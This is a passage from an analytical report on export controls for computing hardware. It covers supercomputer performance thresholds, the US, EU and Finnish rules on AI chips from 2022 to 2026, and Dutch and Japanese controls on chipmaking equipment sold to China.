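2 × 4 × 2.4 billion = 19.2 billion operations per second = 0.0192 trillion

0.0192 × 0.3 = 0.00576 WT

The first APP limit was 0.75 WT, about 130 times the performance of one of these desktops. A buyer could still connect 130 of them without a licence, because APP, like CTP, does not add up the performance of machines on an ordinary network.

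The next table shows the limit on the dual-use list by the year it entered American rules. The desktop scores are calculated from manufacturers' specifications for typical high-end processors.

| Year | Limit (WT) | Desktop of the time (WT) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.75 | 0.006 |
| 2011 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| 2012 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 2014 | 8 | 0.07 |
| 2015 | 12.5 | 0.07 |
| By 2017 | 16 | 0.08 |
| 2018 | 29 | 0.1 |
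| Early 2020s | 70 | 0.15 |

Members raised the limit seven times despite the consensus rule, and desktops never came close to it. The pressure to raise it more likely came from servers with graphics processors. A server with eight of Nvidia's V100 chips, a common choice for AI work in 2018, scores about 19 WT if all eight count together, which is above the old limit of 16 and below the new one of 29. Members do not publish their reasons, so this is only a plausible explanation.

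### How quickly a fixed number ages

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already described fixed supercomputer limits as obsolete and proposed indexing performance levels instead, although this was not a finding of the main panel. The 1995 study found that the most powerful uncontrollable computer was about as fast as the median machine on the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest computers, and predicted that the two would rise together for at least two years. A government could therefore have tied its limit to that median, so that the limit rose without another negotiation.

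But an index tracks the market rather than military need. If a weapons programme needs 10,000 MTOPS, a machine that fast is just as useful to it after other customers have bought faster ones. An automatic increase makes sense only once the control has stopped working, and officials have to judge that case by case. Goodman's annual review would have allowed for such judgements, but the government then left its civilian limit for China and Russia at 7,000 MTOPS for almost four years before raising it five times in thirty months.

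Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) became outdated, but it had also never measured memory or the connections between processors. Frequent updates would have kept the control threshold current without fixing this omission.

### Controls that outlived their purpose

Slow revision also keeps old controls in force. In November 1997 Congress passed a law that required exporters to give notice before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China and Russia, and required officials to inspect it after delivery. The president could raise the notice level only by sending Congress a justification and waiting six months. In July 1999 President Clinton announced an increase to 6,500 MTOPS, which took effect in early 2000. In the meantime, Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 desktop as a computer that the government treated as a weapon.

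By January 2002 officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers that were no longer advanced enough to need a licence. Clinton had said a year earlier that he favoured ending the controls on fast computers, but the law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the requirements.

The Wassenaar Arrangement had little to do with these changes. Its members lifted controls on general-purpose microprocessors in a list revision of February 2002, but BIS did not apply the change until January 2003, so most of the delay was again American.

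The commercial harm seems to have been modest by 2004. The United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China that year, about 3% of its worldwide exports of these goods, and companies applied for licences for only $35 million of computer equipment, software and technology. These figures leave out sales that buyers never attempted because of the rules. The harm was probably greater in the mid-1990s. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, so most of the earlier licences were apparently for machines that officials no longer thought worth checking.

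### Where AI chips differ

AI chips look less controllable than the servers of 1995 on several of Goodman's factors. They are small, resellers trade them, and Nvidia sells millions of them a year, whereas some computer companies in 1995 had trouble tracking a few hundred machines. A reader of the 1995 study would have expected the smuggling into China.

Many of the military jobs in the study needed one machine, so a single illegal sale could defeat the control. Training a leading AI model, however, takes tens of thousands of chips, so a hundred smuggled chips are not enough. A control that some buyers evade can still limit how many large models a country trains, but it will not stop a military user who needs only a few chips to run an existing model.

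Clustering is also less of a loophole than it was in the 1990s, when buyers could build clusters from ordinary processors that several companies sold to millions of customers. AI clusters use the controlled chips themselves, which very few companies can make. A buyer can still connect a larger number of slower chips that fall below the limit, but will spend more on electricity and networking.

APP is a poor measure for this hardware because it leaves out operations on numbers shorter than 64 bits, and AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's B300 is much faster than the H100 at AI work, but it performs fewer than 2 trillion 64-bit operations per second, against more than 30 trillion for the H100. With the lower weight, the B300 scores under 0.6 WT and the H100 more than 9. CTP would have counted the shorter operations at reduced weight, and total processing performance,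 the current American measure for AI chips, also counts them.

Even a measure that counts the right operations can miss what makes a chip useful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) puts the processing power of Nvidia's H20 at about a sixth of the H200's. Yet the Institute for Progress, which campaigned against H20 sales, calculates that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, the running of a trained model. Inference speed often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, which CTP also left out.

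## The case of AI chips, from the US rule of 2022 to the European list of 2026

BIS issued its first general controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The latest update of the EU's dual-use list, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, added more advanced computing chips and took effect 49 months later, on 20 November 2026. The EU had already listed AI chips a year before this update, and Finland had listed them on its own a year before the EU, so the 49 months do not measure how long Europe took to copy the American control. Both of these earlier entries used a higher threshold than the United States, and neither came from a Wassenaar plenary.

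The American rules kept changing over the same period. The US dates in this table come from the Federal Register, government announcements and Nvidia's filings to investors.

| Date | Government | Step | Full months since 7 October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | United States | First general rule on AI chips | 0 |
| 17 November 2023 | United States | Redrafted thresholds take effect | 13 |
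| 15 September 2024 | Finland | National entry on AI chips | 23 |
| 15 January 2025 | United States | AI Diffusion Rule published | 27 |
| 9 April 2025 | United States | Licence requirement for the H20 | 30 |
| 13 May 2025 | United States | Withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule announced | 31 |
| August 2025 | United States | First licences for H20 sales to China | 34 |
| 15 November 2025 | EU | First common entry on AI chips | 37 |
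| 8 December 2025 | United States | H200 sales to China announced | 38 |
| 19 November 2026 | United States | Rule on remote access and five further countries | 49 |
| 20 November 2026 | EU | More advanced computing chips added | 49 |

The British update due on 1 December 2026 also covers "advanced computing technologies", according to the notice that Mr. Sanctions reproduced.

### How officials measure an AI chip

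Total processing performance (TPP) combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) uses the same formula as the current American rules:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what an AI model does. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so an exporter can multiply the speed on a datasheet by the bit length. The chip's total score is the sum of the scores of all its processing units.

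Most AI chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives roughly the same score either way. Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 4,992 at both lengths. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. Datasheets often also quote a doubled speed, which the chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the data, but the formula excludes that figure.

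For three of Nvidia's chips, the calculation is:

- A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

### The thresholds of 2022

The US government began with a letter on 26 August 2022, telling Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. The October rule turned this requirement into a general entry, 3A090, on the US control list. BIS released the rule on 7 October, and the chip controls applied from 21 October.

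The entry covered a chip only if its speed multiplied by bit length (later called TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so BIS had evidently set the thresholds just low enough to cover it. The H100 was far above both.

BIS had a sensible reason for testing the links between chips, since a fast processor with slow links spends much of its time waiting for results from other processors. But the rule covered only chips that met both criteria, so a manufacturer could avoid it by keeping a chip below one of the two thresholds.

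By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which matched the A100's arithmetic speed but had its links to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a version of the H100 with links slowed to the same speed, followed in the spring of 2023. Both were legal, and the H800 was more than three times as fast as the A100, the chip on which BIS had based its threshold.

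Slower links turned out to be a modest handicap for DeepSeek. The company reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers had written to make better use of the links. Companies without such unusually good engineers may have lost more. Still, DeepSeek's result shows that a chip outside the 2022 control could be used for the kind of training the control was meant to prevent.

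### The redraft of October 2023

BIS announced new thresholds on 17 October 2023, which were to take effect a month later. Within a week the government told Nvidia to apply them to its main data-centre chips immediately.

The new version of 3A090 dropped the test of link speed. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence for China and several other countries, so the rule now covered the A800 and H800. BIS also expected that manufacturers might sell several smaller chips in place of a large one, so it added a measure called performance density. This is a chip's TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the parts made with three-dimensional transistors. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 was covered if its performance density reached 5.92.

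A second band below that had a somewhat lighter procedure for some exports. It covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which uses the same silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of the arithmetic capacity switched off. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, roughly 10% below the threshold of 3.2. It therefore fell outside both parts of the control. Nvidia kept the chip's memory fast, which TPP does not measure, so the H20 could beat the H100 at running trained models.

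In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The letter also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. BIS had dropped link speed in 2023 and now brought it back 17 months later, this time as one of several grounds for control.

BIS took a year to announce restrictions on the A800 and H800, and another 17 months after those took effect to restrict the H20. Both delays were longer than the nine months between a proposal to Wassenaar and its adoption, even though no foreign government had a vote on either decision. The second delay may have been deliberate. Officials could see what kind of chip their thresholds would allow, and they may have preferred letting China buy a weaker American chip to leaving the whole market to Huawei.

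### Two years of reversals

On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost any country. Eighteen allies were largely exempt, and most other countries had quotas. The basic national quota was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled exports of some of the most advanced AI models.

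Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The formal repeal came 18 months later, on 19 November 2026. Until then the text stayed in the regulations, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it was unclear whether some parts were still valid, because those parts had codified earlier BIS guidance.

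Policy on individual chips changed even faster. Three months after the H20 letter, Nvidia said the US government had assured it that licences would be granted. The government began granting them in August, under an arrangement in which Nvidia would pay it 15% of the revenue. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, so it is hard to know how many Nvidia would otherwise have sold after the US reversal.

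President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which the United States had been keeping from China since 2022, and almost seven times that of the H20. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and said it would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, is well below both limits.

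Between April 2025 and January 2026, the United States therefore went from restricting a chip with a TPP of 2,368 to considering licences for chips nearly nine times as powerful. This change did not depend on the Wassenaar calendar. Its supporters argue that selling American chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on them, while opponents argue that it gives away the main advantage the controls had created.

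### Remote access and five further countries

The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again, this time on renting computing power abroad. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case.

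The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between linked buildings. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s have a combined TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the limit. But a company just under the limit can still train a substantial model, given enough time. DeepSeek reported that V3 needed about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 757 H100s could supply in roughly five months.

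The rule also applies after the sale. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain one. BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not think they pose the same threat.

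Exporters now need American licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Chips going to companies with American headquarters or American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Commerce Department also warned that it would consider import restrictions, further licence requirements and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

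The United States waited 49 months after its first rule to regulate this kind of rental. The new limit may still change because the public can comment until January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main points of dispute.

### What the European lists cover

Finland acted before the EU did. Aalto University's *National control list* (2024), an unofficial English text of the Finnish list in force from 15 September 2024, has an entry for chips with a TPP of at least 6,000 and a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The entry uses the same two tests as the American rule of October 2022, but with a higher threshold for processing performance. By the time Finland adopted it, BIS had dropped the transfer-rate test because manufacturers had found a way around it. Under this entry, an exporter in Helsinki would have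 needed a licence for an H100 but not for an H800.

The EU's first common entry on AI chips, 3A501.a.16, took effect on 15 November 2025. It covers any chip with a TPP of 6,000 or more, regardless of its link speed. The next table compares the four controls, using Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | US rule, 2022 | US rule, 2023 | Finnish list, 2024 | EU list, 2025 |
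|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered | No | No |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Covered | No | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Covered | No | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No | No | No |

The European list therefore does not cover the A100, the chip around which the United States built its control in 2022. This matters less than it would have three years earlier, because the A100 was five years old by then and Nvidia had released newer chips. The lack of a density test in the European entry matters more, because a manufacturer could sell large numbers of chips with a TPP of 5,900 without a European licence. The entry is stricter than the US rule in making no exception for chips sold to consumers, so it covers the RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card with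 a TPP of about 6,700.

The Commission gave no reason in the regulation for choosing 6,000. Negotiators may have allowed for three years of progress in chips, or some governments may not have accepted a lower figure. The regulation's example of a chip that meets the threshold performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but 300 × 16 is 4,800. BIS used the same example in its own rule, where the threshold is 4,800. The European drafters apparently started from the American wording, raised the threshold and missed one of the numbers that depended on it, the 300, which should be 375. An exporter who relied on the example would conclude that the A100, at 312, needs a licence, although the formula puts it below the threshold.

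The 2026 regulation then expanded the list of integrated circuits under 3A501, according to AEB. The Brussels Times, reporting the Commission's announcement, lists electronic assemblies and chips with one or more digital processing units among the additions. The announcement gives no thresholds. The update strengthened a control that had existed for a year, so counting Europe's delay up to the update would overstate it by twelve months. The first entry came after 37 months, but it was a narrower control.

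The EU and US controls also apply to different transactions. BIS requires licences for particular destinations and for companies headquartered in certain countries, and it applies the foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad. An item on the EU list needs authorisation for export to any country outside the EU. EU controls can also apply to goods passing through the EU and to sales that a broker in the EU arranges between other countries. They do not limit the rental of computing power. The EU's 2025 entry on chips leaves out high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has controlled under 3A090 since December 2024.

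### Where the European entry came from

Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains that numbers in the 500s mark items on which the multilateral groups had not agreed. The AI chip entry, 3A501, is one of them. The European Commission (2025) also blamed Russia for the deadlock. According to its memorandum on the 2025 update, EU governments told the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items.

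The 2026 update followed the same pattern. *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* (Bollhalder, 2026), a guide for Swiss exporters, describes it as a mix of what the groups decided in 2025 and EU controls that go further. The chair's statement on the 2025 plenary mentioned no new controls, so the EU almost certainly added the new chips to the list on its own.

The agreed Wassenaar list has long had an entry for "neural network integrated circuits", with no speed threshold, but governments have not applied it to graphics processors. The wording dates from a time when the term meant specialised and mostly experimental devices. If the entry had covered the A100, BIS would not have needed 3A090. In the EU list, the old entry now has a cross-reference to the new one.

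Finland's national control list still had its own entry for graphics processors and similar chips in July 2026, eight months after the EU's entry took effect, according to Lester (2026) in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*. The Finnish government proposed a law on 5 November to remove overlaps with the EU regulation, as reported in *Export Control News* from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs.

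### How far American law reached without Wassenaar

US law controlled the leading AI chips even though the Wassenaar list had no entry for them. Nvidia and AMD design their chips in the United States, so US law covered them from the start. Most other leading AI chips come from factories that use American machines or software, which brings them under the foreign direct product rule. The November 2026 rule kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope for advanced computing chips.

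The American rule also covered foreign designs, such as those of the British company Graphcore, which developed its AI chips in Bristol and had TSMC make them in Taiwan. In November 2023 Graphcore said it would stop selling in China and cut most of its staff there because of the new American restrictions. Its fastest chip performed 350 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 5,600. That is above the American threshold but below the one the EU later chose, so the American rule stopped sales that the EU's listing would have allowed.

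South Korean companies such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI are in the same position, since Samsung and TSMC make their chips with American equipment. BIS has even claimed authority over Chinese designs, warning companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American law because the chips were probably designed or made with American technology.

A Wassenaar listing would therefore have covered few AI chips that American law did not already cover. It would not have covered chips exported from China, which is not a member. A listing would be more useful if factories abroad stopped depending on American tools.

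Even without objections, a proposal made in March 2023 would have reached European law only in about November 2024, a year before the actual entry. By this estimate, the lack of consensus accounts for one year of the three-year delay. If the experts had needed a second round to agree on the text, the chips would have been listed when they actually were.

A text agreed in 2023 might also have contained the wrong control. The proposal would have had to follow the American rule then in force, which included a test of link speed. BIS abandoned that test in October 2023, just as the Experts Group would have been finishing its work. The delegates would have had to rewrite the entry in a few weeks, postpone it to the next year or adopt a control that already failed to cover the H800. Judging by Finland's list, they could easily have adopted that control. Any correction would then have needed the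 consent of all 42 members.

### What a common list would have added

Customs enforcement is the most practical gain from listing a chip locally. American law can forbid a foreign dealer to resell a chip, but customs officers in the dealer's country enforce local law. If the chip is not on the local list, they usually have no reason to stop it.

Singapore and Malaysia show the problem. In early 2025 Singapore's government told its parliament that it enforces multilaterally agreed export controls but has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones. That February, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Malaysia began to require permits for the export and transit of American AI chips in July 2025. It had to use a general power over unlisted goods, and said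 it was still considering whether to add the chips to its list of controlled goods.

Neither country is a member of Wassenaar, and Singapore takes part in none of the four export control groups, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* notes. A Wassenaar listing would therefore not have bound them. But both countries, like Taiwan, have modelled their dual-use lists largely on the EU's, so an entry agreed at Wassenaar would probably have reached all three lists eventually. It would probably also have given Singapore the multilateral basis it had asked for. The EU's 2025 entry may have part of the same effect if these governments copy items that the EU added without a Wassenaar decision.

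A common list would help less with re-exports. American rules still apply when a chip is resold abroad, while most other governments lose control of goods once they leave the country. A common list would not change this, but it would require a separate licence whenever a chip left a participating state for a non-participating one. In 2024, a German company reselling H100s to a buyer in Central Asia would have needed permission from Washington under American re-export rules, but normally none from Berlin unless there were signs of military use. Since November 2025 it has needed European authorisation as well. That makes evasion riskier for companies in the EU, but it does not affect dealers in countries without such a list.

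Legitimacy is harder to measure, but American policy gave other governments reasons to complain. The AI Diffusion Rule treated ten EU countries as favoured allies and restricted what the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, could buy. The European Commission objected that the EU was a single market and a security partner. The dispute has continued since the rule's withdrawal. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that on 30 November the EU told Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe.

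Governments would find it easier to defend a control they had helped write, and the United States might not have had to threaten trading partners to get its rules enforced. But a Wassenaar entry could not have committed those governments to US policy on China, since each would have stayed free to approve its own exporters' sales.

The United States would have had the same freedom. From 15 November 2025, exporting Nvidia's H200 chip from the EU to any destination required a licence. Twenty-three days later, President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell it to China.

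## The case of chipmaking equipment, where the United States needed other suppliers

American law covered nearly every AI chip, but much less of the equipment that makes chips. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese companies sold more than 99% of the world's lithography steppers and scanners, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. American companies lead in other steps, such as depositing thin layers of material and inspecting the result. If the United States had restricted only its own companies, Chinese factories could have kept buying lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Japanese toolmakers would have had a reason to develop substitutes for American tools. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace the American tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two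 with Dutch or Japanese help.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands are close partners and could reach an agreement without Russia. The time they took gives some idea of how much delay would remain if Wassenaar had no consensus rule.

### One list, different decisions

In April 2002 GAO published a study of how China was acquiring chipmaking equipment. Its staff interviewed more than 170 people, visited factories in China, and compared the smallest features that factories in each country could make, measured in microns (thousandths of a millimetre).

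| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

GAO put China's lag in chipmaking at seven to ten years in 1986 and at two years or less by 2002. Much of the progress came from abroad. Five of China's eight newest major factories were joint ventures with companies such as NEC and Philips, and foreign investors fully funded the other three. The figures therefore reflect what factories in China could do with foreign machines. Chinese-made equipment was still not good enough for a modern factory. The Defense Department doubted that China was only one generation behind, but it relied partly on a study that used 1997 data, while GAO had collected its own data in 2001.

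The Wassenaar list already set a threshold of 0.50 micron for this equipment, but European, Japanese and American officials were all licensing sales to China of machines at least two generations more advanced. GAO concluded that the Arrangement had not affected China's purchases, because the United States was the only member that considered them a cause for concern.

Members could also reach opposite decisions about the same buyer. In May 1998 the United States refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell a machine to a semiconductor institute in Hebei. The machine grows crystal layers for chips whose uses include missiles and satellites, and officials feared that the Chinese military would get it. The institute bought an equivalent machine from Aixtron in Germany, and the United States formally protested to the German government.

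In 2001 SMIC cancelled an order with the American company ETEC because the export licence was taking too long, and bought from Micronic in Sweden instead. The Commerce Department later approved the sale of a more advanced machine to SMIC. Companies told GAO of six such lost sales, but GAO could verify only two of them.

The United States was not strict either. From 1997 to 2000 it refused only 0.4% by value of licence applications to export the equipment to China, and its officials had not inspected any of the machines there in five years. The equipment was already on the control list and governments were approving the sales, so listing it faster would have made no difference.

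### The machines just outside the list

Lithography machines differ mainly in the light they use. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are older, and the more advanced ones use 193 nanometres. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, have a film of water between the lens and the silicon, which lets them print finer patterns.

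According to CSIS, the Wassenaar entry covered a lithography machine if its wavelength was shorter than 193 nanometres or if its "minimum resolvable feature size" was 45 nanometres or less. To calculate this size, an exporter multiplies the wavelength by 0.35 and divides by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can use. For ASML's immersion machines, with an aperture of 1.35, the result is:

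193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 = 50 nanometres

Immersion machines therefore met neither test, since their wavelength is exactly 193 nanometres and they missed the second threshold by five nanometres. The formula also leaves out multiple patterning, in which a factory prints one layer in several passes to place lines closer together than a single pass allows. This technique lets factories use immersion machines to make "7-nanometre" chips (the name of a generation rather than a measurement).

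The entry did cover EUV machines, and it was in force before any Chinese company had received one. The Netherlands relied on this ordinary Wassenaar entry when it stopped granting licences to sell the machines to China in 2019, which may be the most important refusal in the chip trade. The Dutch government could equally have approved the sales, as governments did with other equipment when GAO reviewed the controls.

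### How long Japan and the Netherlands took to follow

The American rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send 11 types of machine, used only for advanced chips, to any factory in China. Machines used for both older and advanced chips needed a licence only if the factory made advanced chips, which for processors meant the 16-nanometre generation or better. BIS would normally refuse either kind of application from Chinese-owned companies.

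American officials had consulted their allies but did not wait for them. According to CSIS, this was because Chinese companies expected controls and were buying equipment as quickly as they could, and because Washington wanted to show that it was willing to bear the costs it was asking its allies to bear. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in late January 2023.

The table gives the main steps, with dates from the governments' own announcements and rules.

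| Date | Government | Step | Full months since 7 October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | United States | First general rule on equipment for China | 0 |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 types of equipment | 9 |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for the most advanced immersion machines | 10 |
| 17 November 2023 | United States | Wider equipment controls take effect | 13 |
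| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Older immersion machines added | 23 |
| 2 December 2024 | United States | More equipment and more Chinese companies added | 25 |
| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection equipment added | 29 |
| 15 November 2025 | EU | Chipmaking equipment on the common list | 37 |

Eleven of Japan's 23 items are for deposition and four are for lithography, according to the International Energy Agency's policy summary *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024). The rest are for etching, cleaning, heat treatment and inspection.

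The governments reached their understanding in less than four months. Japan then took another six months to turn it into binding rules, and the Netherlands took seven. Japan asked for public comments from 31 March to 29 April and issued rules on 23 May that took effect two months later. The Dutch government announced its plans on 8 March and published an order on 30 June that also took effect two months later.

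The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said early publication would give companies time to adapt, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The early notice also gave their Chinese customers the same amount of time. The Dutch government licensed ASML to complete some deliveries until the end of 2023, so China could receive some of the best immersion machines for almost 15 months after the American rule.

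This was still much faster than Wassenaar. If the same control had been proposed there in March 2023 and nobody had objected, it would have reached European law about 14 months after the Dutch order took effect.

### What stayed outside the controls

The first Dutch order left out two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which can also make 7-nanometre chips. From late 2023 the United States required its own licence for these machines, but only for shipments to certain advanced factories. A year later the Netherlands took over the licensing. The minister, Reinette Klever, said she had acted for security reasons, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). The Jordan Times reported that ASML called it a technical change and expected no effect on its finances. That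 makes sense if ASML mostly had to send the same applications to a different government.

The three countries' rules also differ in what they restrict besides new machines. CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* compares the American and Japanese rules of 2023. House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a congressional investigation of October 2025 into equipment sales to China, adds the Dutch ones. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.)

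| Question | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which destinations do the equipment controls cover? | China and certain other countries | All | All outside the EU |
| Do ordinary machines need a licence if they go to a factory making advanced chips? | Yes | Only some | Only some |
| Can companies service machines already in those factories? | Only with a licence | Yes | Yes |
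| Do the rules cover resale from a third country? | Yes | No | Generally no |

Japan has a simpler export procedure for 42 countries and territories, including Taiwan, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. Japanese law does not stop Japanese engineers who live abroad from working for Chinese chipmakers, while Americans need permission to support advanced chip factories in China. Japan would have to amend its foreign trade law to restrict its own citizens in the same way.

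The United States changed its rules, which made them harder for its partners to match. BIS announced a much larger set of equipment controls in October 2023, less than seven weeks after the first Dutch order took effect. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to many machines made abroad, but exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The House committee argues that Washington could legally apply the rule to all foreign chipmaking machines, because they contain chips made with American technology. American officials have so far preferred to negotiate.

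Servicing may be the most important gap. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. Some experts think China's most advanced machines would stop working within a year without this help. A ban on servicing could therefore weaken factories whose machines arrived before any controls took effect.

ChinaTalk is more doubtful, since the engineers are mostly local and unauthorised suppliers already sell many parts. A Chinese company might even be able to replace the lasers in a DUV machine. But if the ASML machines failed, China would have nothing comparable to replace them. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press the two allies to ban servicing too.

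### What Chinese companies bought

The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the world's five largest makers of chipmaking equipment in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. The five are ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, and together they have 80% to 85% of the world market.

The next table shows when the increase began, using quarterly equipment sales published by SEMI (the industry's trade association) and ASML's quarterly results. SEMI's figures include Chinese-made machines and sales to foreign-owned factories in China, so they only approximate the country's imports.

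| Quarter | Equipment sales in China ($ billion) | China's share of ASML's system sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, quarterly average | 7.1 | 14% |
| First quarter of 2023 | 5.9 | 8% |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 7.6 | 24% |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 11.1 | 46% |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 12.1 | 39% |
| First quarter of 2024 | 12.5 | 49% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 12.2 | 49% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 12.9 | 47% |
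| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 11.9 | 27% |

Sales in China rose by almost half in the third quarter of 2023, when the Japanese and Dutch controls began, and stayed high throughout 2024. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. ASML sold 81 of these machines worldwide in 2022, 125 in 2023 and 129 in 2024, according to its annual reports, so China received about 21, 56 and 90.

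The committee also looked at sales to Chinese companies that were then under some kind of American restriction, though these sales were not necessarily illegal. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to these companies fell by 56%, to $786 million, while the combined sales of ASML and Tokyo Electron to them more than tripled, to about $4.2 billion.

ASML accounts for $3 billion of the $4.2 billion and has no American competitor in lithography, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem that foreign suppliers replaced American ones. Only Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American companies across much of its range. Lam Research sold about $900 million less to restricted companies in 2024 than in 2023, but about $2 billion more to companies that the United States restricted only later. Some of the lost trade may therefore have moved to other Chinese buyers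 of American machines.

### Stockpiling or ordinary growth

Some of these purchases would have happened without any controls. In October 2023 ASML said that it was mostly filling orders from 2022 or earlier. It had previously been unable to deliver even half of what its Chinese customers wanted, and had more machines for them once customers elsewhere postponed deliveries. This plausibly explains the jump in 2023, but the old orders may themselves have been early purchases, since Chinese companies were already buying in expectation of controls before October 2022.

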